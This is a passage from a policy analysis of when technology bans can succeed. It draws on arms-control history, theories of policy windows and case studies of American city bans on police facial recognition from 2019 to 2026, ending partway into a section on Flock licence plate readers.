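A government can also allow limited use. Suppose it lets a tenth of potential users adopt the technology, and this is enough to reveal whether the technology is harmful. The average loss in the first period is then only 0.2. If the technology is harmless, everyone can use it in the second period, and if it is harmful and withdrawal fails, only a tenth of potential users still depend on it. The trial is worth 5 + 0.8r, so even with no chance of withdrawal it is better than full permission, which is worth at most 4. It is also better than the moratorium unless q is above about 0.83.

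Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a more general version of this policy. In their model, nobody can scale the technology back, and people learn about it both by using it and by waiting. A regulator limits how far a company may expand it in each period, which keeps open the option of halting later, and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. They prove that in this model the "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows.

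Limited use is attractive only if it reveals the harm. A trial in one police department could show how often the software picks out the wrong person, but it couldn't show how people behave in a country where every camera recognises them. Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for side effects that become visible only with time, however widely people use the technology.

### Harms that leave no second period

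All of this assumes that people survive the first period and can respond to what they have learned. Browne argues that with superintelligence they might not. If harmful use would cause a single loss, L, and kill everyone, then permission is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4L, or 12 − 0.4L. The chance of reversal no longer matters, because nobody would be left to reverse the decision. With q at 0.3, the moratorium is better whenever L is above 25.5. A loss of 25.5 is only slightly worse than one period of ordinary harm in the example, and far smaller than the loss of everyone.

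Even a small probability of such a harm can outweigh large benefits. If L is 1,000, permission is worse than a permanent ban once the chance of harm exceeds about 2%. The success of late pollution controls gives little reason to expect that late action would work here. As Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulators can catch up with a harm only if natural systems can withstand the damage without a sudden or irreversible collapse.

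Defenders of waiting can answer that people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any experiment. Before new particle accelerators began operating at Brookhaven in New York and CERN near Geneva, a few experts took seriously the possibility that collisions between heavy nuclei could destroy the Earth. Others thought this was impossible. After an expert assessment, the experiments went ahead without disaster, though Parson thinks this may have been luck, as it may have been with recombinant DNA. A rule against any research for which someone could describe a fatal outcome would have stopped these experiments.

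The disagreement is then about how likely the catastrophe is, and trial use is not a safe way to find out. Parson suggests letting experts examine possible routes to harm before the evidence meets the usual standards of scientific proof. On that basis, regulators could impose controls early, provided they can also loosen them as they learn more.

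## The case that timing matters less than competition, substitutes and public shocks

Both earlier views treat a technology's stage of adoption as the main consideration. A third view, based on the history of weapons treaties and studies of how legislatures change course, holds that whether a ban lasts depends mostly on how useful the technology is, whether rivals will give it up too, what could replace it, and whether some event has pushed politicians to act. On this view, a late ban can hold and an early one can fail.

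### What makes arms control succeed

Governments have tried to ban weapons for centuries, so researchers have many cases to compare. The fullest list of success factors comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* by Scharre and Lamberth (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. They count a measure as successful if it restrains what states do, whatever its legal status.

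States first have to want to restrain a weapon. They weigh its military value against its horribleness, which includes the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians and the threat to stability. Military value usually matters more. Most states have stopped using poison gas. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else gives the same advantage.

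States also have to be able to keep to the agreement, which requires a clear rule, such as "no gas", that they can follow in battle. Rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others collapsed in wartime. States also need a way to check whether others comply, and an agreement is easier to reach when few states have to join. The United States and the Soviet Union could check limits on missiles by satellite, and only they had to agree. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states keep to a ban in war mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with it.

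Whether a substitute exists matters too. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work Scharre and Lamberth summarise, found that states resist giving up a weapon if it is their only way to achieve some goal.

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts 2015) identifies how widely armies have deployed a weapon as one of six traits that affect whether states will accept limits on it. The others are its effectiveness, its novelty, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds it causes, how far it upsets the existing order, and its public notoriety. Sean Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, thinks effectiveness may be the most important. He writes that widely deployed weapons tend to resist prohibition but are "by no means prohibition proof".

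Watts calls the link between non-deployment and acceptance of a ban "tenuous", partly because states seldom develop weapons that plainly violate the laws of war. Many undeployed weapons are therefore ones that no army wanted. Demand for those weapons was already low, so bans on them don't show that acting early works.

Acting early can even make a ban harder to agree on. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied the same traits to weapons that few armies then had, and concluded that states were unlikely to agree to specific limits soon. The main obstacle was uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be, which gives generals a reason to keep them.

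### Early bans that failed and late bans that held

Several cases in Scharre and Lamberth's history run against the expectation that early bans hold and late ones fail:

| Ban | Stage | Result | Explanation on the third view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbows, by two popes, 1097 and 1139 | Before widespread use | Failed within decades | Very effective, and rival rulers all wanted them |
| Gas-filled projectiles, 1899 | Before significant use in battle | Failed in the First World War | Value and horror unknown, and a loophole in the rule |
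| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Before use in battle | Held | Little military value lost |
| Firearms in Japan, from 1607 | After widespread use | Held for about 250 years | One government with no domestic rival |
| Gas in war, 1925 | After widespread use | Largely held in the Second World War | Limited value, known horror and fear of reprisal |

These five cases show what is possible but not how often it happens. The most striking contrast is between crossbows and Japanese firearms. Guns were well established in Japan by 1592, when tens of thousands of its soldiers carried them in the invasion of Korea. But the Tokugawa government had ended the country's feudal wars by the time it moved all gunsmiths to one city and began authorising very few orders. A medieval European ruler who gave up crossbows would have faced neighbours who still used them.

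The ban on blinding lasers looks less like a success of early action given what the treaty still allowed. Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development when states negotiated the ban, but their main purpose seems to have been to defeat optical sensors. The treaty also allowed lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily, so armies kept a substitute for a weapon that few of them badly wanted.

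Substitutes can also explain late successes, such as the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, which manufacturers could replace. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter smaller bombs, came after large armies had bought many of them. Australia made sure the treaty's definition exempted an artillery shell it wanted to keep, which releases two anti-tank munitions. Exceptions like this make a late ban easier to accept but reduce what it achieves.

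The two gas bans make a useful comparison because they concern the same weapon. The early ban covered gas delivered in projectiles, and Germany got round it by releasing gas from canisters. The 1925 ban worked better, even though armies had far more experience with gas by then. Supporters of waiting could fairly cite this case too, since wartime use had shown that gas was horrible and did not win wars. Supporters of early bans could answer that this lesson came only after a great many deaths.

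The argument that early bans held because nobody wanted the technology is circular if the only evidence of low demand is that the ban held. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas warns in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people looking back tend to assume an abandoned technology was never viable. He lists many projects that governments dropped despite their apparent promise, including nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Some stopped because of cost or infighting, but a few seem to have stopped because of real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion.

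### Policy windows

The arms control lists are more useful for explaining which bans states can keep than for explaining when a legislature will pass one. To explain the timing, many political scientists use a framework that John Kingdon published in 1984. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*, Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams: the problems competing for attention, the proposed solutions, and politics, which includes the public mood, interest groups and the party in power. A policy window opens when, at the same time, people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and politicians have a motive to adopt it.

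Kingdon's policy window is a political opportunity, usually brief, that can open when a technology is new or after fifty years of use. It differs from the window for a ban defined earlier, which closes as people come to depend on a technology.

New Orleans shows that a policy window can open late. The council was already discussing an ordinance when news of the police searches made the problem impossible to ignore, and it passed the ban even though detectives already used the searches routinely. The same process can undo a ban, and a later rise in violent crime gave opponents their own opportunity.

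Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that politicians often turn to another problem before anyone has time to work out a solution from scratch, and that most policy windows close unused. A campaigner who accepts this account would need to start drafting a law and finding sponsors while the issue is getting little attention, even if the ban comes late.

### Public shocks

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea so that researchers could measure it. In Birkland's definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The event is called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether it will change anything.

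Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over laws on cleaning up oil spills. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to a debate that was already highly polarised. The spill shows that a shock can produce a major law long after an industry has become established. But the resulting law, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, changed how companies prevent and respond to spills and did not ban oil tankers, so it is better evidence for late regulation than for late bans.

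Many public shocks change little. According to DeLeo and colleagues, school shootings capture attention but seldom lead to new policy, because opposing sides fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. They also cite research suggesting that policy windows open more often through accumulated experience than through a single disaster. Gradual harms are at a further disadvantage. If facial recognition slowly makes people used to being watched, as Hartzog fears, there may never be a single event that makes everyone notice the change.

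Military AI may already have had its first such shock. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) describes a missile strike on 28 February 2026 that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, more than 110 of them children. A Military Times investigation found that the likely cause was old data in the Maven Smart System, an AI platform the Pentagon uses for targeting. The data still classified the school as a military compound. Nearly nine months later, countries meeting in Geneva agreed only to open a path towards an agreement on autonomous weapons. The comparison is imperfect because Maven helps people choose targets and is not itself an autonomous weapon. Even so, the Geneva outcome is a bad sign for one option that Lena Trabucco of the University of Copenhagen sets out for governments, which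 is to wait for a first catastrophe to create the political will to act.

### How adoption changes the other factors

Supporters of early bans can accept every factor on these lists and still argue for acting early, because adoption changes the factors. Once one army has a weapon, its rivals have a reason to get it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that arms control becomes harder to maintain when more actors can obtain a technology and when one party's defection tempts others to follow. Adoption can also remove substitutes. A police force that relies on face-matching software for ten years may have few detectives left who work well without it.

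Scharre and Lamberth largely agree that the factors depend on time, which they say "undergirds all the rest". They think early bans are easier in one respect, because armed forces do not yet depend on the weapon and have no internal advocates for it. They warn that once armed forces have integrated an AI system, withdrawing it could be difficult even if states come to want a ban. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, add that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design rules.

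But adoption can also help a ban. The use of gas revealed its horror, and use can also show that a technology is less valuable than its buyers hoped. It also lets lawmakers write more precise rules. Scharre and Lamberth advise that early bans should cover a weapon's purpose, such as blinding people, because its technical details will probably change. Delay therefore makes a technology harder to ban only if adoption hinders the ban more than it helps.

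Wan and colleagues argue for acting on military AI before it is so embedded in military doctrine that no state can accept limits on it. Their evidence gives at least as much support to the view that timing matters less than other conditions. They examined 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Entrenchment is unlikely to explain such a sudden stop, because weapons of very different ages did not all become indispensable at once. Wan and colleagues attribute the earlier successes to mutual trust at a time when both sides were highly vulnerable. Some of those treaties limited nuclear missiles that both superpowers had relied on for decades.

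### Cases that could separate the views

If adoption creates rivals, comparing early and late bans only among countries with similar numbers of rivals that have the technology can give the wrong answer about timing. Suppose forty countries ban the same weapon, which they all wanted equally at the start. Whether they act early or late, 75% of bans hold where few rivals have the weapon and 25% hold where many do.

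| | Few rivals have the weapon | Many rivals have the weapon | All bans that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 early bans | 12 of 16 held | 1 of 4 held | 13 (65%) |
| 20 late bans | 3 of 4 held | 4 of 16 held | 7 (35%) |

If the rivals acquired the weapon during the delay, waiting cut the success rate from 65% to 35%. A researcher who compared only countries with similar numbers of rivals would miss this harm and find that timing made no difference, because the rivals were a result of waiting. In the earlier example of 100 bans, it was right to separate wanted technologies from unwanted ones, because the demand existed before anyone chose when to act.

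A better test would match technologies by their value, verifiability, rivals and substitutes before adoption, then compare bans imposed at different stages. If late bans lasted as long as early ones, that would support the third view. If late bans failed more often, researchers would then need to find out whether new rivals, lost substitutes or users' dependence caused the failures.

The two gas bans fall short of this standard because a world war separated them and their rules differed. American cities come closer, because their police forces could use similar facial recognition software, none faced a foreign army, and all could fall back on ordinary detective work. If the third view is right, a city's crime rate should predict its ban's survival better than whether its police had used the software before.

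## Facial recognition: city bans from 2019 to 2026

If dependence undoes bans, American cities whose police already used facial recognition should have abandoned their bans more often than cities whose police did not. About two dozen places have passed bans, which is enough for a rough comparison. It is rough because few places have repealed a ban and police forces have often kept quiet about using the software. In a city with no known use before its ban, police may have used the software without anyone requesting the emails that would show it.

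### The first wave and the lull after it

San Francisco, Somerville in Massachusetts, Oakland and Berkeley passed the first four bans in 2019, the trade news site Biometric Update reported. Roughly 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020, and five more municipalities added them in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. No city added a ban in 2022 or early 2023.

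Many of the 2020 bans followed the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer that May. Austin's council passed its ban a month later, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants, according to a Washington Post investigation by MacMillan (2024).

Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?* reports that by March 2023 the campaign group Fight for the Future had counted Vermont and 21 local governments that had at some point passed bans. In May 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, also counted Vermont and 21 cities or counties. Neither count matches the 23 that Biometric Update's numbers add up to, probably because the groups define a ban differently. But the identical totals fourteen months apart suggest that the movement had stalled.

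Some governments considered a ban but did not adopt a full one. Washington State's governor signed a law in March 2020 that restricted police use without forbidding it, according to The Star's *Washington State signs facial recognition curbs into law; critics want ban* (2020). Maine's 2021 law forbids most government use but lets police use the software under strict rules. State police helped negotiate the law, and both chambers passed it unanimously, according to the ACLU of Maine. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, Reuters, 2022) reports that officials in West Lafayette, Indiana, rejected a ban twice within six months, citing the software's value in investigations.

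Interest in restricting facial recognition revived in 2026. A Minnesota legislator introduced a bill in February to stop all state and local agencies from using it, according to Townhall's *This State's Lawmakers Are Pushing a Bill That Would Ban Facial Recognition* (2026). The Hawaii Senate's *SB 2049* (2026), which would have restricted police use, failed. In New York, bills to ban police and city use are still pending, according to Ban the Scan's campaign page *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*.

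Lawmakers have had more success restricting facial recognition in shops than its use by police. In May 2026 the council in Syracuse, New York, voted unanimously to ban biometric surveillance in most businesses, after news that the grocery chain Wegmans was using it in New York City, Central Current reported. The rule against Syracuse's own use is weaker because it is a former mayor's 2020 order, which a later mayor could cancel. By August, New York City's mayoral administration and most of its council backed a similar bill, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026). Many of the city's stores already use the software, so a ban there would take away a tool that businesses rely on.

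### San Francisco

San Francisco's police had tried facial recognition but did not depend on it in May 2019, when the city banned its use by police and other city departments. The supervisors approved the ban eight to one, with exceptions for the airport and the port, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) noted that local opposition was minimal. Companies and residents could still share their camera footage with detectives.

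Other agencies in the region could still use facial recognition, which led to a dispute in 2020. The police had circulated a photograph of a man suspected of illegally firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran the picture through its own software and sent back a name. City officials objected that the ban ruled this out. The police replied that several officers had already recognised the man, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. The centre's director said that the city's ban did not bind it and that withholding a possible match would be the worst thing he could do.

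Officers also asked directly for facial recognition searches. The police department told the supervisors about five such requests in 2020 and 2021, in cases that included a robbery and a stabbing. Two officers had asked an intelligence centre, and one of them had also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them, but the city imposed no penalty on the department.

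Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, believes the five requests do not account for all the searches. He says officers commonly sent "be on the lookout" notices with suspects' photographs to agencies that might choose to search for a match themselves. The spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Outsiders have little evidence for judging who is right, because police reports rarely mention facial recognition, even where it is legal.

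Voters may also have loosened San Francisco's ban. In March 2024 they approved Proposition E, which allows police to fly drones equipped with facial recognition, according to the local news site SFist (2024). If that is right, the ban now has an exception for new police equipment, even though the police had no working facial recognition system to protect when the ban passed.

### Minneapolis

Minneapolis banned facial recognition when its police were already using it. The department had no system of its own, but county records showed that it had used the Hennepin County sheriff's software 237 times in five years, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. Officers thus used it regularly, a little less than once a week, but far less than police in New York, who made more than 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019.

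The council passed the ban unanimously in February 2021. It stops city agencies from buying the software, using a partner's system or asking a partner to run searches for them. The Tenth Amendment Center (2021), a group that campaigns against federal power, pointed out that the ban also bars agencies from using information derived from the software. The ban has narrow exceptions, and departments can apply publicly for more.

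The police chief, Medaria Arradondo, objected that nobody had consulted him. The ACLU of Minnesota answered that its staff had raised the matter with him in quarterly meetings. Floyd had been killed in the city nine months earlier, and the chief's opposition had little effect. One supporter of police oversight told Vice that before that summer the ban "would have been a harder argument to make" to the average white, middle-aged resident. The killing made residents willing to overrule the police even on subjects unrelated to it, such as facial recognition.

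The Ban the Scan campaign still cites Minneapolis's facial recognition ban as a model for New York. The ban took away a tool that Minneapolis police had used almost weekly, and it has outlasted the one New Orleans passed two months earlier.

### New Orleans

New Orleans had invested heavily in surveillance before its council discussed a ban. In late 2017 the city began installing cameras under a $40 million public safety plan that also paid for a monitoring hub, according to The Lens' *Neighborhoods Watched*. After reporters revealed in 2020 that detectives had asked state and federal agencies for help with facial recognition, the police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he had not known his department had access to the technology and that it had no policy on using it.

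Not all of the council members who supported a ban wanted it to be permanent. Jason Williams, who sponsored the ordinance, and Helena Moreno argued for banning the technology at least until the city had a full policy or the software had become more reliable, The Lens reported. The ordinance the council passed in December 2020 covered both facial recognition software and information derived from it. But the city could still use evidence from a search if no city official had requested it or known about it.

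Eighteen months later, reports of homicide had risen 67% over two years compared with the two years before, according to Dave. Ferguson said the police needed technology to solve the crimes, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell's administration also pressed for a repeal. After the council let searches resume in July 2022, it tried to make officers get a judge's approval for each one. The criminal court's judges refused, saying they did not yet understand the technology, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*. The final rules called for quarterly reports instead and allowed searches for 47 kinds of crime, including purse snatching.

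The police then made little use of the power they had fought for. From October 2022 to July 2023 they submitted 15 requests, of which one was cancelled and one refused. The other 13 produced five possible identifications, two of which the police judged to be bad matches. Biometric Update reported that nobody was arrested as a result. A police spokeswoman told Governing that officers obtained an arrest or a warrant in two cases, though only after further investigation or a separate inquiry. On either account, a few leads in nine months cannot have had much effect on the city's murder rate.

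During the same period, officers got far more help from a private network. Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, has about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, and about 200 of them can recognise faces. When the authorities announce that they want someone for a serious crime, Lagarde or a colleague enters the person's details, and the cameras scan passers-by for that face. The system has done this since 2022 and sent officers live alerts with the matched person's location, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*.

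The 2022 rules did not provide for this. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns against such systems, argued that the rules let police request a search in a particular case of violent crime, whereas Project NOLA was checking everyone who walked past. Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick, Ferguson's successor, suspended the alerts to her officers in April 2025 after concluding that they probably broke the ordinance. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement the following month.

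Kirkpatrick then asked the council to make the alerts legal. She complained of a "double standard" because the state police and federal agencies still received them, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. She pointed to the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street that January and to the escape in May of ten prisoners, one of whom the cameras had helped to identify. Two council members drafted an ordinance, which the council postponed several times. One of the two withdrew it in August 2025, and his mayoral campaign said the ordinance needed more study, including of a new state law on immigration enforcement.

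None of these events has removed the cameras. In August 2026, a critical Current Affairs article, *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, described them as still multiplying. Project NOLA has no formal agreement with the city, so the council has no contract to cancel. The building owners could switch the cameras off, but they pay a monthly fee to have them.

### Virginia's one-year ban

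Virginia's ban also began with a disclosure, that police in Norfolk had been using facial recognition without the knowledge of the mayor or most of the city council. The news reportedly prompted a state delegate, Lashrecse Aird, to propose a law in 2021, and a state senator's amendments made it stricter. The law stopped local and campus police from using the software directly, but state police could still run searches for them.

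The legislature replaced this law a year later. From July 2022, police could use software that scored at least 98% for accuracy in a federal test, with little variation between demographic groups. The new law barred live surveillance and did not allow a warrant based on a match alone.

The ban's opponents complained about how it was passed. Scott Surovell, the senator behind the 2022 law, told Governing that the legislature had not properly discussed the strict amendments, and some police who were used to the software were surprised by them. He told Dave that company lobbyists, who had little say in the first law, came prepared for the second. Aird thought the companies wanted a model they could use against bans elsewhere. A ban that surprises its opponents is easier to pass, but they can organise before the next session.

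### Milwaukee

Milwaukee's police department banned its own use of facial recognition. At a meeting in April 2025, the department proposed getting its own system and acknowledged that it had used other agencies' systems for years without a policy. All 29 residents who spoke opposed the proposal, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin's *Facial Recognition*. The city's Equal Rights Commission voted unanimously against it in July, TMJ4 reported.

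The department wanted a deal with Biometrica, which would have provided two free licences in exchange for 2.5 million mugshots, according to FOX6 News' *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. The county sheriff was considering a contract with the same company. Kilmer reported in Urban Milwaukee that the sheriff's contract would not have needed the county board's approval because it cost the county nothing. Lawmakers often learn of a technology when somebody asks them to pay for it, so an agency can start to depend on a free licence without a vote.

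On 5 February 2026 more than 60 residents attended a meeting of Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission, which oversees the city's police department. Commissioners learned that officers had kept using facial recognition while the department drafted its policy. Less than a day later the police chief, Jeffrey Norman, announced a ban (Holmes, 2026, *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*). His chief of staff said the department still thought the technology useful but valued public trust more. The police union said it was "deeply concerned and disappointed".

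Norman had reason to act before the council or the commission did. State law lets the chief set police policy, but ten of the fifteen council members can overrule him, and both bodies were ready to intervene (Jannene, 2026, *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). The sheriff, Denita Ball, also gave up her plans to use facial recognition, citing concerns about who might get hold of the data "in the current national climate" (FOX6 News, *Milwaukee County Sheriff's Office won't use facial recognition tech*).

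The department's first announcement used the word "moratorium", which is more accurate than "ban" because the halt lasts only until the department finishes its policy. Norman or a successor could also end it with another directive. Milwaukee shows that police can stop using a tool they have borrowed for years, at least before they have signed a contract for it, but it is too early to tell whether they will go without it for long.

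It may also be hard to tell whether officers obey. When the ACLU of Wisconsin asked for records of past searches, the department replied that it did not track requests in individual investigations. The ACLU then examined 16 cases that the police had presented as successes and found a handful in which the police reports never mentioned facial recognition. The department has logged its searches only since 2024.

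### Searches by other agencies

Most of the known workarounds involve an officer in a city with a ban and a colleague in a place without one. In Austin, police received results from at least 13 searches by the police of Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north. Austin officers explicitly asked for six of them between May 2022 and January 2024, and it is unclear whether they asked for the other seven. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives shared his name as someone who could help. After receiving one set of photographs, an Austin officer replied, "That's him! Thank you very much". Police later charged the man with aggravated assault.

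Some ordinances permit this kind of help. The Markup reviewed 17 bans in early 2021 and found six cities where officials thought police could still obtain results from outside:

| City | Outside sources the police could use, by officials' account or the ordinance's text |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Systems run by other government agencies |
| Boston | Other agencies |
| Alameda, California | Other agencies, such as the FBI |
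| Madison, Wisconsin | Businesses, and other agencies under similar wording |
| Northampton, Massachusetts | Other agencies and businesses |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Other law enforcement agencies, but not businesses |

Lawyers can disagree about what these bans allow. An ACLU lawyer argued that Northampton's police chief had misread the city's ban, which forbids spending any staff time on facial recognition. There was little doubt in Pittsburgh about what the bill allowed. Councilman Ricky Burgess voted for it even though he told his colleagues that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and that the bill was "simply for window dressing".

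On paper, the rules in Minneapolis and Austin prevent police from getting around the ban by asking outside agencies for searches, and those in New Orleans mostly do. Minneapolis forbids its officers to ask a partner for a search. Austin's resolution covers "information obtained" from the technology and lets officers use it only in cases of imminent danger, with the city manager's approval. The Leander searches happened anyway. A ban probably needs a clause about outside agencies to work, but the Austin case shows that officers may ignore the clause if they expect nobody to find out.

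The number of known violations also depends on who keeps records. San Francisco's five requests became public because the city requires an annual report on surveillance technology, and Austin's because reporters obtained emails and had confidential sources. A city without such a report could have had many requests and appear to have had none. Comparing cities by known violations would therefore make the ones that monitor their police look worse.

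San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition before they depended on it, but the region's intelligence centre was already using it. A ban can therefore be early for a city's own police and still come after the agencies they work with have started using the technology.

### Did prior use predict failure?

The main cases compare as follows, using the tests of adoption, obedience and duration.

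| Place | Known use before the rule | Adoption | Obedience | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Trials, but no use when banned | Ordinance, 2019 | At least five forbidden requests, no matches | Seven years, with exceptions added |
| Minneapolis | 237 searches in five years | Ordinance, 2021 | No violations documented | No known repeal |
| Madison | Limited use in trafficking cases | Ordinance, 2020 | The ban permits the earlier use | No known repeal |
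| Austin | Unclear | Resolution, 2020 | At least 13 outside searches | No known repeal |
| New Orleans | Regular requests to the state | Ordinance, 2020 | Police accepted live alerts despite the looser 2022 rules | Partly reversed after 19 months |
| Virginia | Undisclosed use in Norfolk and elsewhere | State law, 2021 | State police could search for local police | Replaced after a year |
| Milwaukee | Occasional use through neighbours | Police directive, 2026 | Too early to judge | Lasts until a policy is ready |

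Both repeals happened where police had used the software before the ban. That fits the argument from dependence, but it could easily be a coincidence. In seven places, it is reasonably clear whether police had already been using the software, and enough time has passed to judge whether the ban lasted. Police had been using it in Minneapolis, Madison, Pittsburgh, New Orleans and Virginia, but not in San Francisco or Somerville. If prior use made no difference and two of the seven places dropped their bans at random, there would be a 48% chance (5/7 × 4/6) that both had prior use. Classifying all two dozen places would make the result more informative, although hidden use would still put some of them in the wrong group.

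If the dependence argument is right, late bans should also contain more exceptions for existing uses, and the evidence for this is a little better. Madison's council voted 17 to 2 for its ban but let police keep using the software to investigate human trafficking, according to The Daily Cardinal's *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (2020). Pittsburgh exempted searches that, by Burgess's account, were already happening. In these cities dependence seems to have weakened the ban when it was written, so there was less reason to repeal it later.

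Prior use can also help a ban to pass. In Virginia, New Orleans and Milwaukee, the discovery that police had been using the software secretly, or without a policy, led to the decision to stop them. Hidden use gave campaigners a scandal, although supporters of early bans tend to treat adoption purely as an obstacle. It also meant that the new rules immediately had opponents who knew what they were losing.

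### Other explanations for the repeals

Crime could instead explain why New Orleans lifted its ban, since the mayor gave it as the reason. But Dave described rising crime as a national problem in 2022, and most cities kept their bans through it. New Orleans also declined to loosen its rules in 2025 after a terrorist attack and a jailbreak. Crime may therefore matter most when it rises for a long time, or when a mayor and a police chief campaign on it together. Testing this properly would require crime rates for every city with a ban, including those that never considered repeal.

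Lobbying looks more important in Virginia. Vendors had growing reasons to want police customers. Clearview AI, for example, settled a privacy lawsuit in May 2022 by agreeing not to sell its main product to private companies in the United States. But lobbying does not always work. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city of Portland, Oregon, which it had never lobbied before, and in September 2020 Portland still passed a ban covering both its police and businesses open to the public.

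Another explanation is that the original case for the bans weakened. Many councils had cited research showing that the software misidentified Black people more often than white people. By 2022 federal tests were reporting large gains in accuracy, and one found little variation by skin tone or gender, although another agency's tests still found that major tools failed disproportionately on African Americans. Virginia's second law made accuracy a condition of use. A ban justified by a technical fault is hard to defend once engineers appear to have fixed the fault. Selinger and Hartzog's objection, that accurate software would be used more and so be more oppressive, still applies when accuracy improves, but councils relied on it less.

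Two repeals are too few to separate these explanations, because several applied in each case. Both New Orleans and Virginia had used facial recognition before banning it, but New Orleans also had rising homicides and a determined mayor, while Virginia had prepared lobbyists and a hastily amended law. The closest to a controlled comparison is between New Orleans and Minneapolis, which passed bans two months apart despite their police chiefs' doubts. Police in both cities had already used other agencies' software, but only New Orleans retreated from its ban, so this kind of prior use cannot be enough by itself to cause a retreat. The comparison doesn't show whether crime, local politics or heavier use made the difference, since nobody has published a count of the New Orleans searches before 2020.

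There is also no good evidence from these cities that lifting a ban reduces crime. A before-and-after comparison in New Orleans would be misleading for two reasons. Councils tend to lift bans when crime is unusually high, and it is then likely to fall whatever the police do. Project NOLA's alerts also began in the same year as the repeal, and the police say they kept no records of them. A researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that no public log shows how many matches were made or how many were wrong. A useful study would compare cities that lifted bans with similar cities that kept them, but this would be difficult because cities that pass bans are unusual. Eight of the places named in this section's sources are in the San Francisco Bay Area or Massachusetts, where voters and neighbouring councils may influence both policing and crime.

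Since 2025, federal immigration enforcement has given city leaders a new reason to distrust shared surveillance. Speakers in Milwaukee and the sheriff there had it in mind, and it affected the withdrawn ordinance in New Orleans. In August 2026 New Orleans, despite a budget crisis, decided not to apply for a $300 million federal programme that pays for high-tech policing in cities that cooperate with deportations (Ludwig 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police*). Mayor Helena Moreno, who made that decision, had argued as a councilwoman in 2020 against waiting to ban facial recognition.

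## Can a technology in wide use still be withdrawn?

The police in New Orleans, Minneapolis and Milwaukee never owned the facial recognition software they gave up, so licence plate readers are a more direct test of the reversal chance, r. Thousands of American communities pay for these readers, have mounted them beside their roads and use them every day.

### Flock's licence plate readers

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells networks of roadside cameras to police forces, businesses and neighbourhoods. The software logs each passing plate with the time and place, and alerts police when a car is on a "hot list" or linked to an investigation (Fortune, 2026). Police can also search data from cameras in other participating communities, so the system becomes more useful to each force as others join. In Arthur's model, this kind of rising payoff locks buyers in.

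Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products. The campaign group DeFlock counts more than 130,000 plate readers nationwide, according to NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026).

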